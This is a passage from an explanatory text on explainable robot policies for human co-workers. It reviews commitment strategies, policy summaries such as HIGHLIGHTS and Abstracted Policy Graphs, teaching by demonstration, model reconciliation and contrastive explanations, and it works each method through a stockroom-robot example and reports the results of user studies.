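The most direct remedy is for the robot to commit to its choice for a stated time. Fernandes and Sardinha recommend making their manager's commitments last longer than one step. During that time, however, the robot can't take advantage of favorable new information.

Suppose the stockroom robot is waiting at a blocked corridor with a low battery, and the co-worker would like to sweep the floor around it. If the robot promises to stay for three minutes, she can start at once. Without the promise, it waits four minutes on average. With it, the robot stays for three minutes, and there is a 42% chance that the corridor is still blocked and it has to wait another four on average. Assuming that the corridor stays free once it has cleared, the average wait is

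3 + (3/4)³ × 4 ≈ 4.7 minutes,

so the promise costs the robot about 40 seconds. A ten-minute promise would raise the average to 10.2 minutes and cost more than six.

Xie and colleagues' robot arm uses much shorter durations. Each target covers at most about one second, and half of the targets in its training data covered 0.4 seconds or less. Such short targets let the arm correct itself often, but they are too short for a person to plan around. A long commitment also needs exceptions, since the robot has to stop if someone steps in front of it, and each exception is another part of the policy that the person has to know.

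If a robot writes out its plan, its designer can make its movements follow the text. In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the robot writes its next subtask, such as picking up the soup, and generates up to ten possible movement sequences. A simulation predicts how each would end, another AI model compares the results with the text, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes. This improved success by up to 15% on new combinations of familiar tasks. The process took about a third of a second and required a simulation of the robot's surroundings. The experiments had an exact one, which would not be available in a real kitchen. If someone moves the soup after the check, the chosen sequence may no longer fit the plan.

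A gentler method is to subtract points whenever the robot changes its choice. This helps most when two options are nearly equal. Suppose the stockroom robot can revise its choice until it sets off. Its estimate of the chance that the battery will die on a detour varies between 1.5% and 2.5%, so the detour loses between 4.5 and 5.5 points. Waiting loses 5, so the robot keeps switching between the two. A penalty of 1 point for switching would stop this, because neither option is ahead by more than half a point.

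The robot will now sometimes keep to an option that is up to 1 point worse. A larger penalty makes its announcements more reliable but slows its response to real changes. With a penalty of 3, a robot that had a high battery and had chosen to wait would keep waiting at a blocked corridor, even though the detour is 2 points better. The policy also becomes harder to learn, because the robot's choice now depends on its previous one. With three possible previous choices, the table grows from four rows to twelve.

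The designer can instead let the robot switch freely and have it announce each switch. The robot stays flexible, but the person has to listen and change what she is doing. A robot that chooses ten times a second and drops its subtask in 2% of those choices would switch every five seconds on average, or 16 times in an 80-second game. Reporting every switch could bring back the stream of messages that overwhelmed the students in the pilot, while a six-second silence hides some of them. More careful wording would take almost no effort. Saying "For now I'm fetching an onion" lets the person know that the choice may not last, though it doesn't help her predict what the robot will do next.

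A forecast learned from behaviour, like the one in Wang and colleagues' experiment, also leaves the policy unchanged. If the robot usually drops the onion when its partner reaches the pot first, a forecasting program can learn this and predict the switch before the manager makes it. The designer has to record enough of the robot's behaviour to train the program, and do so again whenever the policy changes. Nothing makes the robot follow the forecast, so the person needs to know how often the forecast is wrong before she relies on it.

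## Teaching people what a policy does across situations

A person who knows what the robot does in every state can work out its next move whenever she can see which state it is in. She does not need to know the reasons behind the robot's choices. With the stockroom robot, she would only have to learn a table with four rows.

Most robots would need a much longer table. In *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans in Integrated Virtual and Physical Training*, Qian and Unhelkar (2024) taught people about a robot that sorts blocks into two bins. Six places on a tabletop and the robot's gripper can each be empty or hold one of four kinds of block, which gives 5^7 = 78,125 states. Reading a table with a row for each state would take more than 100 hours at five seconds a row. But the robot follows a short rule. It picks up tall red blocks first, then tall green, small red and small green,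 and it puts tall blocks in one bin and small ones in the other. So the number of states matters less than whether the rows follow a pattern a person can grasp.

When outcomes depend on chance, the person also has to know which states are likely to follow. A policy may respond to patterns that have no everyday names, such as an arrangement of pixels in a robot's camera images. People also may not want to put much effort into learning the policy of a robot they pass twice a day.

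Researchers have tried to reduce this effort by answering one question at a time, merging rows of the table, showing only a few rows, or choosing examples from which a person can work out the rest.

### Answering "When do you do that?"

The co-worker could ask the stockroom robot, "When do you take corridor B?" To answer, a program can collect the recorded states in which the robot took B and look for the shortest condition that fits all of them and no others. "Corridor A is occupied" is too broad, because the robot sometimes waits when A is occupied. "The battery is high" is also too broad, because the robot takes A when A is free. The two conditions together fit, so the robot can answer, "When corridor A is occupied and my battery is high." If she asks about corridor A, the program can leave out the battery, because the robot takes A whenever A is free.

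Hayes and Shah (2017) developed an early system that explains a robot's behaviour by describing the conditions that occur together with its actions. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, note that this system learns a model from demonstrations and needs an operator to specify which variables and functions are important. The system then produces explanations by filling in sentence templates. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), templates usually make explanations clearer than free-form text, but every explanation has to fit a template.

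The operator's choice of variables can make the answers wrong. If the operator leaves out the battery level, and the battery was high at every recorded blockage, the program will answer that the robot takes B "when corridor A is occupied." This answer fits the whole record, but it will be wrong the first time the robot meets a blockage while its battery is low.

Including more variables can cause a different problem. Suppose the robot charges overnight, so its battery is high every morning and low every afternoon. If the operator includes the time of day, "corridor A is occupied and it is before noon" fits the record as well as the true rule does. The co-worker may find this answer more useful, because she can see a clock but not the battery. But it stops being true if the manager moves the charging to lunchtime, and she couldn't tell that from the answer.

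The worker also has to know what to ask. If she has never seen the robot wait, she has no particular reason to ask in which situations it waits.

### Merging states into a graph

Topin and Veloso instead summarise the whole policy in an *Abstracted Policy Graph*. Each point in the graph is a group of states that the robot treats alike, labelled with the action it takes there. Arrows show how likely the robot is to go from one group to another.

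Their program needs the robot's policy, a record of what followed its actions, and the *value* of each state, which is the score the robot can expect from then on. Robots that learn by trial and error usually produce all of these during training. The program first discards any recorded action that the finished policy would not take. It then groups the remaining states by action and checks whether each group should be split further. For a yes-or-no feature, such as whether the battery is high, it calculates

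I = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀ p₁),

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group's states in which the feature is absent and present, and q₀ and q₁ are the average values of those states. If the size of I is above a threshold for any feature, the program splits the group with the largest I on that feature and repeats the calculation. When no feature exceeds the threshold, it counts how often the robot went from each group to each other group.

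We can do this for the stockroom, counting the delivery of one box as the whole task. Grouping by action gives three groups, and only the "take A" group contains more than one state. Corridor A is free in both of that group's states. Each state is worth 9 points, since the robot gains 10 for the box and loses 1 for the minute. For the battery, I is therefore (9 − 9) × √(½ × ½) = 0, which means the battery doesn't matter when the corridor is free, so the program leaves the group whole.

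To add the arrows, suppose that corridor A is occupied one time in five when a box is ready. Suppose also that the battery stays at the same level all morning, and that the battery was high on half of the recorded trips through A. As before, a blocked corridor clears with probability 1/4 each minute.

| Group | Action | Then takes A | Then takes B | Then waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A free | take A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
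| A occupied, battery high | take B | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| A occupied, battery low | wait | 25% | 0% | 75% |

The first row averages mornings when the battery is high with mornings when it is low, so it doesn't describe either kind. If the battery is high, the robot goes on to take B 20% of the time and never waits. If the battery is low, it waits 20% of the time and never takes B.

The error also affects predictions made by following several arrows in a row. Suppose the robot has just taken B, so its battery must be high. According to the graph, there is an 80% chance that it takes A next and then a 10% chance that it waits, so the chance of both is 8%, but the true chance is zero. Topin and Veloso acknowledge this kind of error, which comes from assuming that the next group depends only on the current one.

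The program can avoid the error if the values cover more of the morning. Suppose nine more boxes will follow this one. Each blockage loses the robot two more points when the battery is low (5 instead of 3), so a low battery makes the state worth 9 × 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 points less, and I has a size of 1.8. Topin and Veloso suggest setting the threshold to the smallest gap between the best action and the second best. In the stockroom, this gap is half a point. It occurs at a blocked corridor with a high battery, where taking B loses 3 points, while waiting a minute and then following the policy loses 1 + ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 3 = 3.5 on average. Since 1.8 exceeds this threshold, the program would split the "take A" group by battery level, and every arrow would be exact. But the graph would then have four groups, as many as the table has rows, so the co-worker would have just as much to learn.

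The method condenses a policy more in larger problems. Topin and Veloso tested it on simulated manufacturing tasks in which a program makes a product from parts, some of which require other parts. A state records which items the program has, so each additional item doubles the number of states. In tasks ranging from 32 states to more than a billion, the number of groups rose less than in proportion to the number of items. In an example with eight items, one group contained every state in which the program had items 2 and 3, whatever else it had. The program always made item 1 in those states, a rule that a person could remember as a single sentence.

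The groups also extended fairly well to states missing from the record. In tasks with 15 items, when the record covered only a tenth of the states, the method was right more than 93% of the time about whether a feature mattered. When the record covered 80% of the states, it was right 98.7% of the time. Its predictions of later actions were consistently right when nothing happened by chance, but when parts could be lost at random, the predictions became less accurate the further ahead they went.

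These figures measure how well the graph matches the policy, not how well people understand it. Topin and Veloso were still running a study with people when they published. The tasks also suit the method, because every feature is yes-or-no, such as whether the agent has item 3. The 2022 survey lists relaxing this reliance on yes-or-no features as future work.

Other researchers have since formed the groups differently. According to a later survey with the same title, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, published in a journal in October 2026, McCalmon and colleagues (2022) use a clustering program and describe each group in a sentence. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023) group states by which features most influence the robot's decision, and show one typical state from each group. A typical state is easy to look at, but the person has to guess which other states belong to the group.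 A picture of the stockroom robot setting off down corridor A when its battery is high wouldn't show whether it does the same when the battery is low.

### Showing selected moments

People could also learn a policy by watching the robot, but they might have to watch for a long time before it did anything informative. HIGHLIGHTS, a program by Amir and Amir (2018), therefore selects short clips from a long recording. It scores each state s by

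I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the score that the robot expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The score is high when a bad choice would be costly. Each clip shows a high-scoring state together with what happened just before and after it, so the viewer has some context.

Here are the stockroom robot's scores, again for a single box. They exclude the 10 points for delivery, which would cancel out, and the option of driving into a blocked corridor. "Wait" means waiting one minute and then following the policy.

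| State | Best action | Worst action | I(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free, battery high | take A (−1) | take B (−3) | 2 |
| A free, battery low | take A (−1) | take B (−13) | 12 |
| A occupied, battery high | take B (−3) | wait (−3.5) | 0.5 |
| A occupied, battery low | wait (−5) | take B (−13) | 8 |

If there is room for two clips, HIGHLIGHTS will choose the two states with a low battery. The co-worker will see the robot drive through an open corridor and wait at a blocked one. She will not see it take B, and could easily conclude that it never does. The state with the open corridor scores highest because a needless detour on a low battery would be a serious mistake, even though anyone would expect the robot to take the short corridor there.

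These may be the right clips if the co-worker has to decide whether to trust the robot when its battery is low. According to the 2022 survey, methods of this kind tend to pick out extreme moments. Those moments are useful to see when mistakes have serious consequences, but they don't show how the robot's different behaviours fit together. In a complicated task, they may be so far apart that a viewer can't connect them.

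Amir and Amir also made a version that selects more varied clips. It compares each candidate state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps whichever has the higher score. This keeps near-copies of one dramatic moment from filling the summary, but it still doesn't account for what the viewer already believes.

### Choosing demonstrations for what they teach

The best example for a learner is often one she would have predicted wrongly. If the co-worker believes the robot waits at every blockage, she would learn most from seeing it take B when its battery is high, the state that HIGHLIGHTS ranked last.

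Lee, Admoni and Simmons developed a teaching method on this principle in several papers from 2021 onwards. As *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* describes it, they assume that the robot's score is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps it takes and the number of muddy squares it crosses. They also assume that people watching the robot try to work out the weights and then use them to predict what it will do elsewhere. Each demonstration narrows down the possible weights w by the inequality

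w · (μ* − μ) ≥ 0,

where μ* counts the features that the robot meets on its own path and μ counts those on a path that the person might have expected instead.

For example, the simulated taxi described earlier loses one point per step and an unknown number m for crossing a muddy square. If a learner sees it take two extra steps to avoid one muddy square, she can conclude that m is at least 2. If it drives through a muddy square on another map to avoid four extra steps, she can conclude that m is at most 4. She can now predict that on any map the taxi will take one extra step to avoid a muddy square, but not six. She still can't tell what it will do if avoiding the mud takes three extra steps, so a good teacher would show her a map like that next.

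The teaching program tracks what a learner probably believes by keeping a large collection of possible weights. After each demonstration, it treats the weights that agree with the demonstration as more likely and the others as less likely, especially those that disagree strongly. It can then pick a demonstration to correct the remaining errors. The lessons begin with simple trade-offs and get harder. The learner also takes short tests, and if she gets one wrong, the program shows her answer next to the robot's actual path.

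This method depends heavily on the robot making the best choice according to its score and on the learner knowing which features count. A person who copies the paths she has seen, without thinking about how they are scored, would learn much less from the same demonstrations. The weights a learner infers may also differ from the robot's real ones, because different weights can lead to the same behaviour.

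### How well people learn

Researchers have published many more ways of explaining policies than tests of whether the explanations work. In the 2022 survey, only 12 of 49 papers included studies with people. In the 2026 survey, which covers work up to 2024, only 55 of 238 papers compared the quality of their explanations with that of any other method's explanations. The 2026 survey still uses HIGHLIGHTS and Abstracted Policy Graphs, both at least seven years old, as examples of their types. We have little evidence about whether the newer alternatives teach people more.

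In *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured how well people worked with a robot, but they never changed the layout, so they did not test coverage. In one of their two games, a person and a robot each had to collect a jewel in a maze. The jewels were behind doors that opened only while the other player stood on a button, so the two had to agree on who would do what first. In the other game, a person had to cross an open space without colliding with two robots.

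The researchers recorded many rounds of each game and sorted them into a few strategies. For each strategy, they found the *landmarks*, which are states that every round with that strategy passes through. In the maze, a landmark might be the state in which one player stands on the upper button and the other has the upper jewel. One group of participants saw pictures of the landmarks with short captions, and another saw a video that paused at each landmark to show its caption. A third group saw a plain video, and a fourth got no explanation.

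The researchers removed data with technical errors, which left 43 of the 49 participants in the analysis. In the maze, people who had seen landmarks finished their first game significantly faster than those with no explanation, while the plain video made no clear difference. In the crossing game, all three kinds of explanation helped. But each explanation before a first game described one way of playing that game, so the results better support explaining a joint plan than explaining a policy.

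The participants then played with explanations of the other strategies, and finally with a new robot that chose a strategy at random without announcing it. If people had learned the range of strategies from the explanations, they should have adapted to this robot faster than people who had seen none. Pandya and colleagues found no significant difference in either game (p = 0.79 in the maze and 0.29 in the crossing game). The groups had only 7 to 14 people each, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The starting position also never changed, and even the group without explanations had already played several times. To test whether people had learned more than this one layout, the researchers would have had to move the doors and buttons.

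In Qian and Unhelkar's experiment with the sorting robot, people almost certainly faced new situations, because they saw fewer than one in a thousand of the robot's possible states during training. The 24 participants learned from two kinds of example. A teaching program selected some examples to strengthen the correct belief out of 32 possible beliefs about the robot's priorities. Participants created the others by arranging blocks and watching what the robot did. One group used only a simulated robot, while the other could also try things out on the real one.

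The test had 15 questions about ordinary arrangements of blocks. In ten, people predicted the robot's next action. In the other five, they had to create an arrangement that would lead to a given action, such as picking up a tall red block from the sixth place. This is a demanding test of coverage, since a person can't pass it just by remembering examples. Another 15 questions concerned unexpected scenes, with several blocks in one place, unfamiliar objects or different lighting.

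| | Simulated robot only | Simulated and real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Examples seen | 46.5 | 53.7 simulated, 10.2 real |
| Learning time | 3.4 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| Ordinary arrangements | 97% correct | 100% correct |
| Unexpected scenes | 75% correct | 81% correct |

People can learn to predict what a policy does in tens of thousands of states from about 50 examples in less than four minutes, if a simple rule connects the states. The experiment doesn't show how much the choice of examples contributed, because everyone had the same teaching program. It also didn't test teaching the rule in a written sentence, which might have taken ten seconds.

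The unexpected scenes were harder because no table of the robot's actions could cover them. If someone puts a shoe among the blocks, the robot's vision software still has to interpret the scene as one of the states it knows, and the robot's action depends on that interpretation. A person can find out what the robot does by experimenting with the real one. One participant put a shoe on the table, and another tried a green pack of chewing gum to see whether the robot would take it for a green block.

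The group with the real robot did slightly better on these scenes, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20), and that group had spent about ten more minutes learning. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that the other group did well by guessing that the robot would ignore unfamiliar objects. Such guesses are less safe with robots like the grasping arms described earlier, which picked up soup instead of salad dressing.

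*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* used harder policies and tested people only on maps they hadn't seen. Besides the taxi, participants learned about a robot that loses fewer points per step while riding a skateboard, so it has to judge whether the skateboard is worth fetching. The study disguised the features, for instance by showing mud as yellow squares, so that people couldn't rely on common sense.

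All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations, based on Lee and colleagues' lessons, but did different exercises between demonstrations. Fourteen predicted the robot's path on a new map. Thirteen did the same and explained their reasoning. The remaining 12 saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave the correct one. The wrong paths came from mistakes people often made in Lee and colleagues' earlier experiments. Everyone took a test straight afterwards, and 30 people returned one or two days later for a second test.

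The type of exercise made no significant difference on either test, and the study's other predictions failed too. Its abstract nevertheless suggests that explaining and correcting wrong paths helped people remember the policies. On average, the two groups that wrote explanations improved between the tests, while the group that only made predictions got slightly worse. But chance could easily have produced these changes too (p = 0.59 for the number of correct paths), and only 8 to 12 people per group took the second test. The study's own estimate of the number needed was at least 20 per group, and perhaps 40.

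The difficulty of the policy mattered more. On the first test, people did much better with the taxi than with the skateboard robot, whose options were closer in cost. In Lee and colleagues' larger experiments, people predicted a robot better when lessons gradually became harder and when they received feedback. Even so, there seemed to be a limit to how well they could learn subtle policies.

The lessons showed participants only what the robots did, but most of the 25 people in the two groups that wrote explanations tried to work out why. Two researchers sorted their 363 explanations by the kind of reasoning they contained. Fifteen people mostly wrote about trade-offs, for example that a green hexagon (a disguised recharging station) wasn't worth the longer route. Only two mostly copied what they had seen, and four mostly restated the task. The 15 who wrote about trade-offs generally predicted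 the robots' behavior better than the others did. This doesn't prove that their way of thinking was responsible, since people who are good at such puzzles may also be more likely to reason that way.

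## Explaining why the robot chooses as it does

A robot could give its reasons for a single plan or for its whole policy, so that people don't have to guess why it acts as it does.

An explanation doesn't help if it only repeats what the person already knows. If the co-worker asks why the stockroom robot took corridor B, for example, it could answer that this got it closer to the packing table, which she already knew. *Explainable Planning* argues that someone who asks "why did you do that?" wants a piece of knowledge that she thinks the robot has and she lacks.

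### Correcting the person's picture of the task

*Model reconciliation* is a method of finding what a person needs to know to see why the robot chose its plan. A *model* is a description of the task: the starting state, the goal, what each action does, and how much each action counts against a plan. The person judges the robot's plan by a different model from the one the robot used to make it. If the plan looks wrong to her, the robot searches for corrections to her model that would make the plan look best.

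Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and let M_H be the person's model. A set of true corrections E fully explains the plan if

C(π, M_H + E) ≤ C(π′, M_H + E)

for every alternative plan π′. The robot then gives her the smallest set that does this.

Suppose corridor A is blocked and the battery is high, so the robot takes B. The co-worker wrongly thinks that a blockage always clears in one minute (it takes four on average), that the trip through A takes three minutes (it takes one), and that the trip through B takes four and a half (it takes three). The table shows how many points she expects the robot to lose after each combination of corrections.

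| Corrected beliefs | Waiting | Going round by B | Does B look best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4.5 | no |
| A | 2 | 4.5 | no |
| B | 4 | 3 | yes |
| blockages | 7 | 4.5 | yes |
| A and B | 2 | 3 | no |
| A and blockages | 5 | 4.5 | yes |
| B and blockages | 7 | 3 | yes |
| all three | 5 | 3 | yes |

One correction is enough, either about B or about blockages. Three mistakes give only eight combinations of corrections to check, but 20 would give more than a million, so it helps to try single corrections first and stop when one works.

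The correction about B can stop working when the co-worker learns another true fact. Suppose the robot tells her only that B takes three minutes, and she later times a trip through A and finds that it takes one. Waiting now seems to lose 2 points and the detour 3, so the robot's plan looks wrong again. If the robot had told her about blockages instead, its plan would still look best whatever else she learned. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call explanations that last in this way monotonic.

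The robot could also correct everything, which takes longer, or correct only her beliefs about the actions in its plan. If her only mistake were about blockages, the robot would tell her nothing under this last method, because its plan doesn't include waiting.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested such explanations in a mock search-and-rescue mission, in which rubble had made a commander's map out of date. In one study, 22 people played the robot and each explained 12 routes by marking corrections on the commander's map. Twelve had to show that the routes were correct and optimal, and mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and mostly marked the smallest set of corrections that was enough. People were more convinced that such corrections were necessary than that they were enough. Many added written remarks, and some compared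 the route's efficiency with that of alternatives.

In a second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best possible or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. Most of those who requested an explanation judged correctly. On a few maps, some people got an explanation that showed the route would work but not that it was the best, and they usually noticed this. These cases are the most convincing, because on the other maps people could have been right by approving every route that came with an explanation. Everyone could request explanations, so the study doesn't show how much worse people would have judged without them.

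The study also shows what it can cost a robot to avoid explanations by doing what people expect. The robot's own best routes cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections. The routes that looked best on the commander's map needed no corrections but cost 16. (Not every map offered both kinds of route, so the comparison is rough.)

When the route was already the best one on their own map, people still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Evidently they couldn't always work out the best route from a map they believed. This is a problem for model reconciliation, which relies on people to do so once their map is correct. Model reconciliation also requires the robot to know what the person believes. In the study, the robot knew the commander's map exactly, but a stockroom robot would have to guess what its co-worker thinks about blockages.

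A person may have all the facts right and still object to a robot's plan because her objective differs from the robot's. In *Toward Natural Explanations for a Robot's Navigation Plans*, Korpan and Epstein have the robot plan one route for its own objective and another for the objective it attributes to the person, then compare the two routes on both objectives. If she wants the shortest route and the robot avoids crowds, it can explain that her route is somewhat shorter but its own is much less crowded.

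The stockroom robot could do the same when it waits at a blocked corridor with a low battery. A co-worker who cares only about speed would go round, which is two minutes quicker on average but 8 points worse by the robot's score. The robot could tell her that going round would save about two minutes but might leave it stranded. Korpan and Epstein tested their method on a simulated robot that travelled to 40 places in an office, but they did not test it with people.

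### Comparing what would have happened

When a person asks why the robot didn't do something else, the robot can also simulate her alternative and report the result. *Explainable Planning* suggests inserting her action into the plan, planning again from there and comparing the quality of the two plans. But the planner may then undo her action.

Suppose the co-worker asks why the robot didn't wait when corridor A was blocked and its battery was high. If the program inserts one minute of waiting and then returns to the usual policy, the robot goes round after that minute unless the corridor has cleared. This loses 3.5 points on average, only half a point more than going round at once. But she was probably asking about a different policy, waiting until the corridor is clear, which loses 5 points.

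van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, turn questions like hers into alternative policies. If Q(s, a) is the score the robot expects from action a in state s, the alternative policy uses

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + bonus(s, a),

where the bonus goes to the actions the person asked about. At the blocked corridor, waiting one minute scores half a point less than going round, so a bonus of more than half a point makes the simulated robot wait. The bonus shrinks as the situation becomes less like the present one, so the simulated robot gradually returns to its usual policy. The designer can set how quickly this happens.

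The program then simulates both policies for a number of steps. It translates the results into everyday terms, such as "in the forest" instead of a pair of coordinates, and marks each outcome as good or bad. The explanation lists what would happen under one policy but not the other. In the stockroom example, the explanation could be "If I go round, the box arrives in three minutes. If I wait for the corridor to clear, it takes five on average."

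Van der Waa and colleagues suggest simulating only the most likely outcome at each step as a shortcut. In the stockroom, a blocked corridor is more likely to stay blocked for the next minute (3/4) than to clear (1/4), so the simulated robot would wait forever, and the explanation would make waiting look far worse than it is. They also allow the program to track every possible outcome, which gives the correct average.

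A comparison based on what actually happened can mislead people in the opposite direction. Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024), in *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, simulated a robot that searches a grid for a hidden target worth 500 points and can gain 3 points by visiting a certain square. Once the robot has found the target, a person can see a better route, through the square and then straight to the target. On that run, the person's route would have scored 334 points, compared with the robot's 270.

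But the robot didn't know where the target was. Averaged over all the target's possible locations, the robot's policy finds it more than twice as often as the person's route does. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair to her. They treat her route as a fixed plan, while the robot's policy responds to what it detects on the way. A person who was really searching would change course too.

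Van der Waa and colleagues surveyed 82 people about which explanations they preferred for the behaviour of a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid while avoiding traps and a monster. Participants saw pairs of explanations, chose the one that better helped them understand the agent, and said which properties had influenced their choice. They preferred explanations that covered the agent's policy rather than a single action, and those that gave plenty of information.

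The survey measured people's preferences, not whether they could predict the agent or work with it. The grid was also very easy. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that the best next move was usually obvious, so an explanation of one move may have seemed trivial. In a harder task, where a single move could be puzzling, people might want that move explained first.

People don't necessarily do better when an explanation compares a policy with another. In the experiment from *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, participants memorised the simple policy of a maze player called Alice and then predicted the moves of other players. Some explanations gave a player's whole policy as a decision tree. Others used a tree marked "same as Alice" wherever the two policies agreed.

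Complete explanations were never clearly worse. People answered faster with the complete explanation when both decision trees were large, or when only the complete one was small. When the complete tree was about twice the size of the other, there was no clear difference in speed. Accuracy didn't differ significantly in any condition. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 people they recruited because they failed the practice questions, so the results apply to people who can read a decision tree.

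This experiment did not test the kind of explanation that van der Waa and colleagues propose, because neither tree showed the consequences of an action. People also had the tree in front of them while they answered, so they could predict a move without knowing the reasons for it. They only had to remember Alice's policy. Still, the experiment suggests that a comparison takes effort to follow, perhaps because the person has to keep the other policy in mind. If a robot answers "why not?" by describing two policies, its answer may be hard to follow.

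### Explaining the score

The robot could also explain the reward function its policy comes from. People can't learn this by watching the robot, since many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) divides such explanations into those that describe the score and those that show behaviour. To describe the score, a robot can list everything that affects it and how much each thing counts, list only the most important things, or combine several into one broader idea. To show behaviour, it can demonstrate its best and worst choices or break down the expected score of each option. The breakdown below is for the stockroom robot when its battery is low and the corridor is blocked.

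| Option | Points lost to time | Points lost to the risk of a dead battery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait, then take A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| take B | 3 | 10 | 13 |

The co-worker can quickly see that the robot waits because of the battery, even though waiting is slower. If she knew only that it loses 1 point per minute and 100 for a dead battery, she would still need to know how long each trip is, how long blockages last and how often the battery dies. Sanneman and Shah warn that people who understand every part of a reward function may still be unable to turn it into a plan.

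They therefore propose testing people in several ways. People could say in their own words what matters to the robot, or pick the relevant factors from a list that includes irrelevant ones. They could also choose the best of several paths or demonstrate the best path themselves. A demonstration gets the mark

1 − (best score − person's score) / best score.

If the battery is high and corridor A is blocked, the robot scores 10 − 3 = 7 for a box by going round. Waiting would score 10 − 5 = 5, so a co-worker who thinks the robot should wait gets a mark of 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71. Someone who had only memorised the policy table would get full marks, so the questions about factors are needed too.

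Sanneman and Shah expected descriptions of the score to work better in simple tasks and demonstrations to work better in complicated ones. Their paper proposes an experiment to test this but reports no results.

Explanations of the score also help when a robot is learning what a person wants. If the person can see which parts the robot has misunderstood, she can correct those instead of guessing what to teach next. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies this idea to a robot arm that identifies what it is unsure about when it asks for a demonstration.

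### Predicting a robot from its goal

The main argument for giving people reasons is that a goal and a few beliefs can summarise a very large policy. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*. We treat something as a sensible agent, work out what it wants and believes, and expect it to do whatever would best get it what it wants. Thellman and Ziemke (2020) point out in *Do You See what I See?* that people rely heavily on beliefs and desires to predict and explain each other's behaviour.

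For the stockroom robot, this saves hardly any effort, since the table has only four rows and the reasons include several numbers. But if the building had ten corridors, each free or occupied, and the robot distinguished ten battery levels, the table would have 2^10 × 10 = 10,240 rows. The reasons would grow by only a few facts about each new corridor.

Reasons can also cover situations that the table leaves out. Suppose the manager opens corridor C, and the trip through it takes two minutes. The old table has no entry for C, but a co-worker who knows the robot's reasons can predict that it will use C when A is blocked and its battery is high, because it loses 2 points by taking C and 3 by taking B. If the battery is low and dies on one in 15 trips through C, the robot loses about 8.7 points on average by taking C, so she can predict that it will still wait for A.

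These predictions depend partly on the robot pursuing its goal competently in the new situation as well as the old one. The robot arms that picked up soup instead of salad dressing failed to do this. Many learned policies work well only in situations like those they were trained on, and a corridor that opened yesterday may be too different.

The person also has to know what the robot perceives. Suppose the stockroom robot detects obstacles only at knee height, and someone has left a plank across corridor A at shoulder height. The co-worker knows the robot's goals and sees that the corridor is blocked, so she expects the robot to go round. But the robot doesn't detect the plank and drives into it. Thellman and Ziemke, in *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, argue that explaining robots is hard largely because people can't reliably tell what a robot knows about the objects and events around it.

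*Do You See what I See?* measured the difficulty people have in judging what a robot has seen. People watched videos in which a robot pointed to the basket that held a ball. Someone then drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other basket. Before the robot moved, the researchers tracked whether viewers looked at the arm nearer the old basket or the new one, which showed whether they thought the robot had seen the change.

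With an opaque curtain, 11 of the 13 people who looked at either arm expected the robot to point to the old basket, as a human would. With a transparent curtain, 4 of 10 expected this, though any human would have seen the ball move. So people didn't simply assume that the robot's eyesight was like their own. These numbers are small because fewer than half of the 30 people in each group looked at either arm in time to be counted.

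The researchers then showed people a robot that defied their expectations by seeing through the opaque curtain or failing to see through the transparent one. At first, only 26% of predictions were correct. After people had watched the robot once, 64% were correct, and this rose to about 70% over the next three trials. But all five trials used the same curtain, so people may have learned only what this robot does behind this curtain.

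Telling people what the robot could perceive seemed to help less. They predicted correctly 63% of the time with this information and 44% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). It clearly helped in the most surprising case, where the robot could see through the opaque curtain. Words may therefore be enough when the fact is simple and striking, but this experiment was too small to show when they aren't.

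*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) suggests that robots could report what they perceive, and use less human-sounding explanations when people are likely to overestimate them. The stockroom robot could say "I detect nothing in corridor A" before it sets off, which would give the co-worker time to shout a warning.

People can also overestimate how well a robot understands what they are thinking. *The challenges of first-and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* (2023) argues that robots act mainly on beliefs about the things around them and have no working understanding of what people believe. If so, a co-worker who expects the robot to stop because "it knows I haven't seen it" is relying on a belief the robot doesn't have.

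### True reasons and plausible stories

A robot's explanation may sound sensible without describing what caused its behaviour. Suppose the stockroom robot waits at corridor A because its battery is low, while someone unpacks a trolley there. A separate program, written to produce friendly explanations, outputs "I'm letting my colleague finish." This fits what the co-worker sees but gives the wrong reason for the wait.

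Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, argue that explanations should follow the robot's actual decision-making, and that being easy to interpret isn't enough. This accuracy matters most when conditions change. If a co-worker wrongly believes the robot waited for her out of politeness, she will expect it to wait next time as well, and it may not.

Stories are especially easy to believe when people hear them after the event. Chakraborti and colleagues note that someone who sees a robot drive through a corridor she thought was full of rubble will conclude for herself that the rubble has gone, so the robot can leave that out of its explanation. But people can fill the gaps in a false story in the same way, because they already know how it ends.

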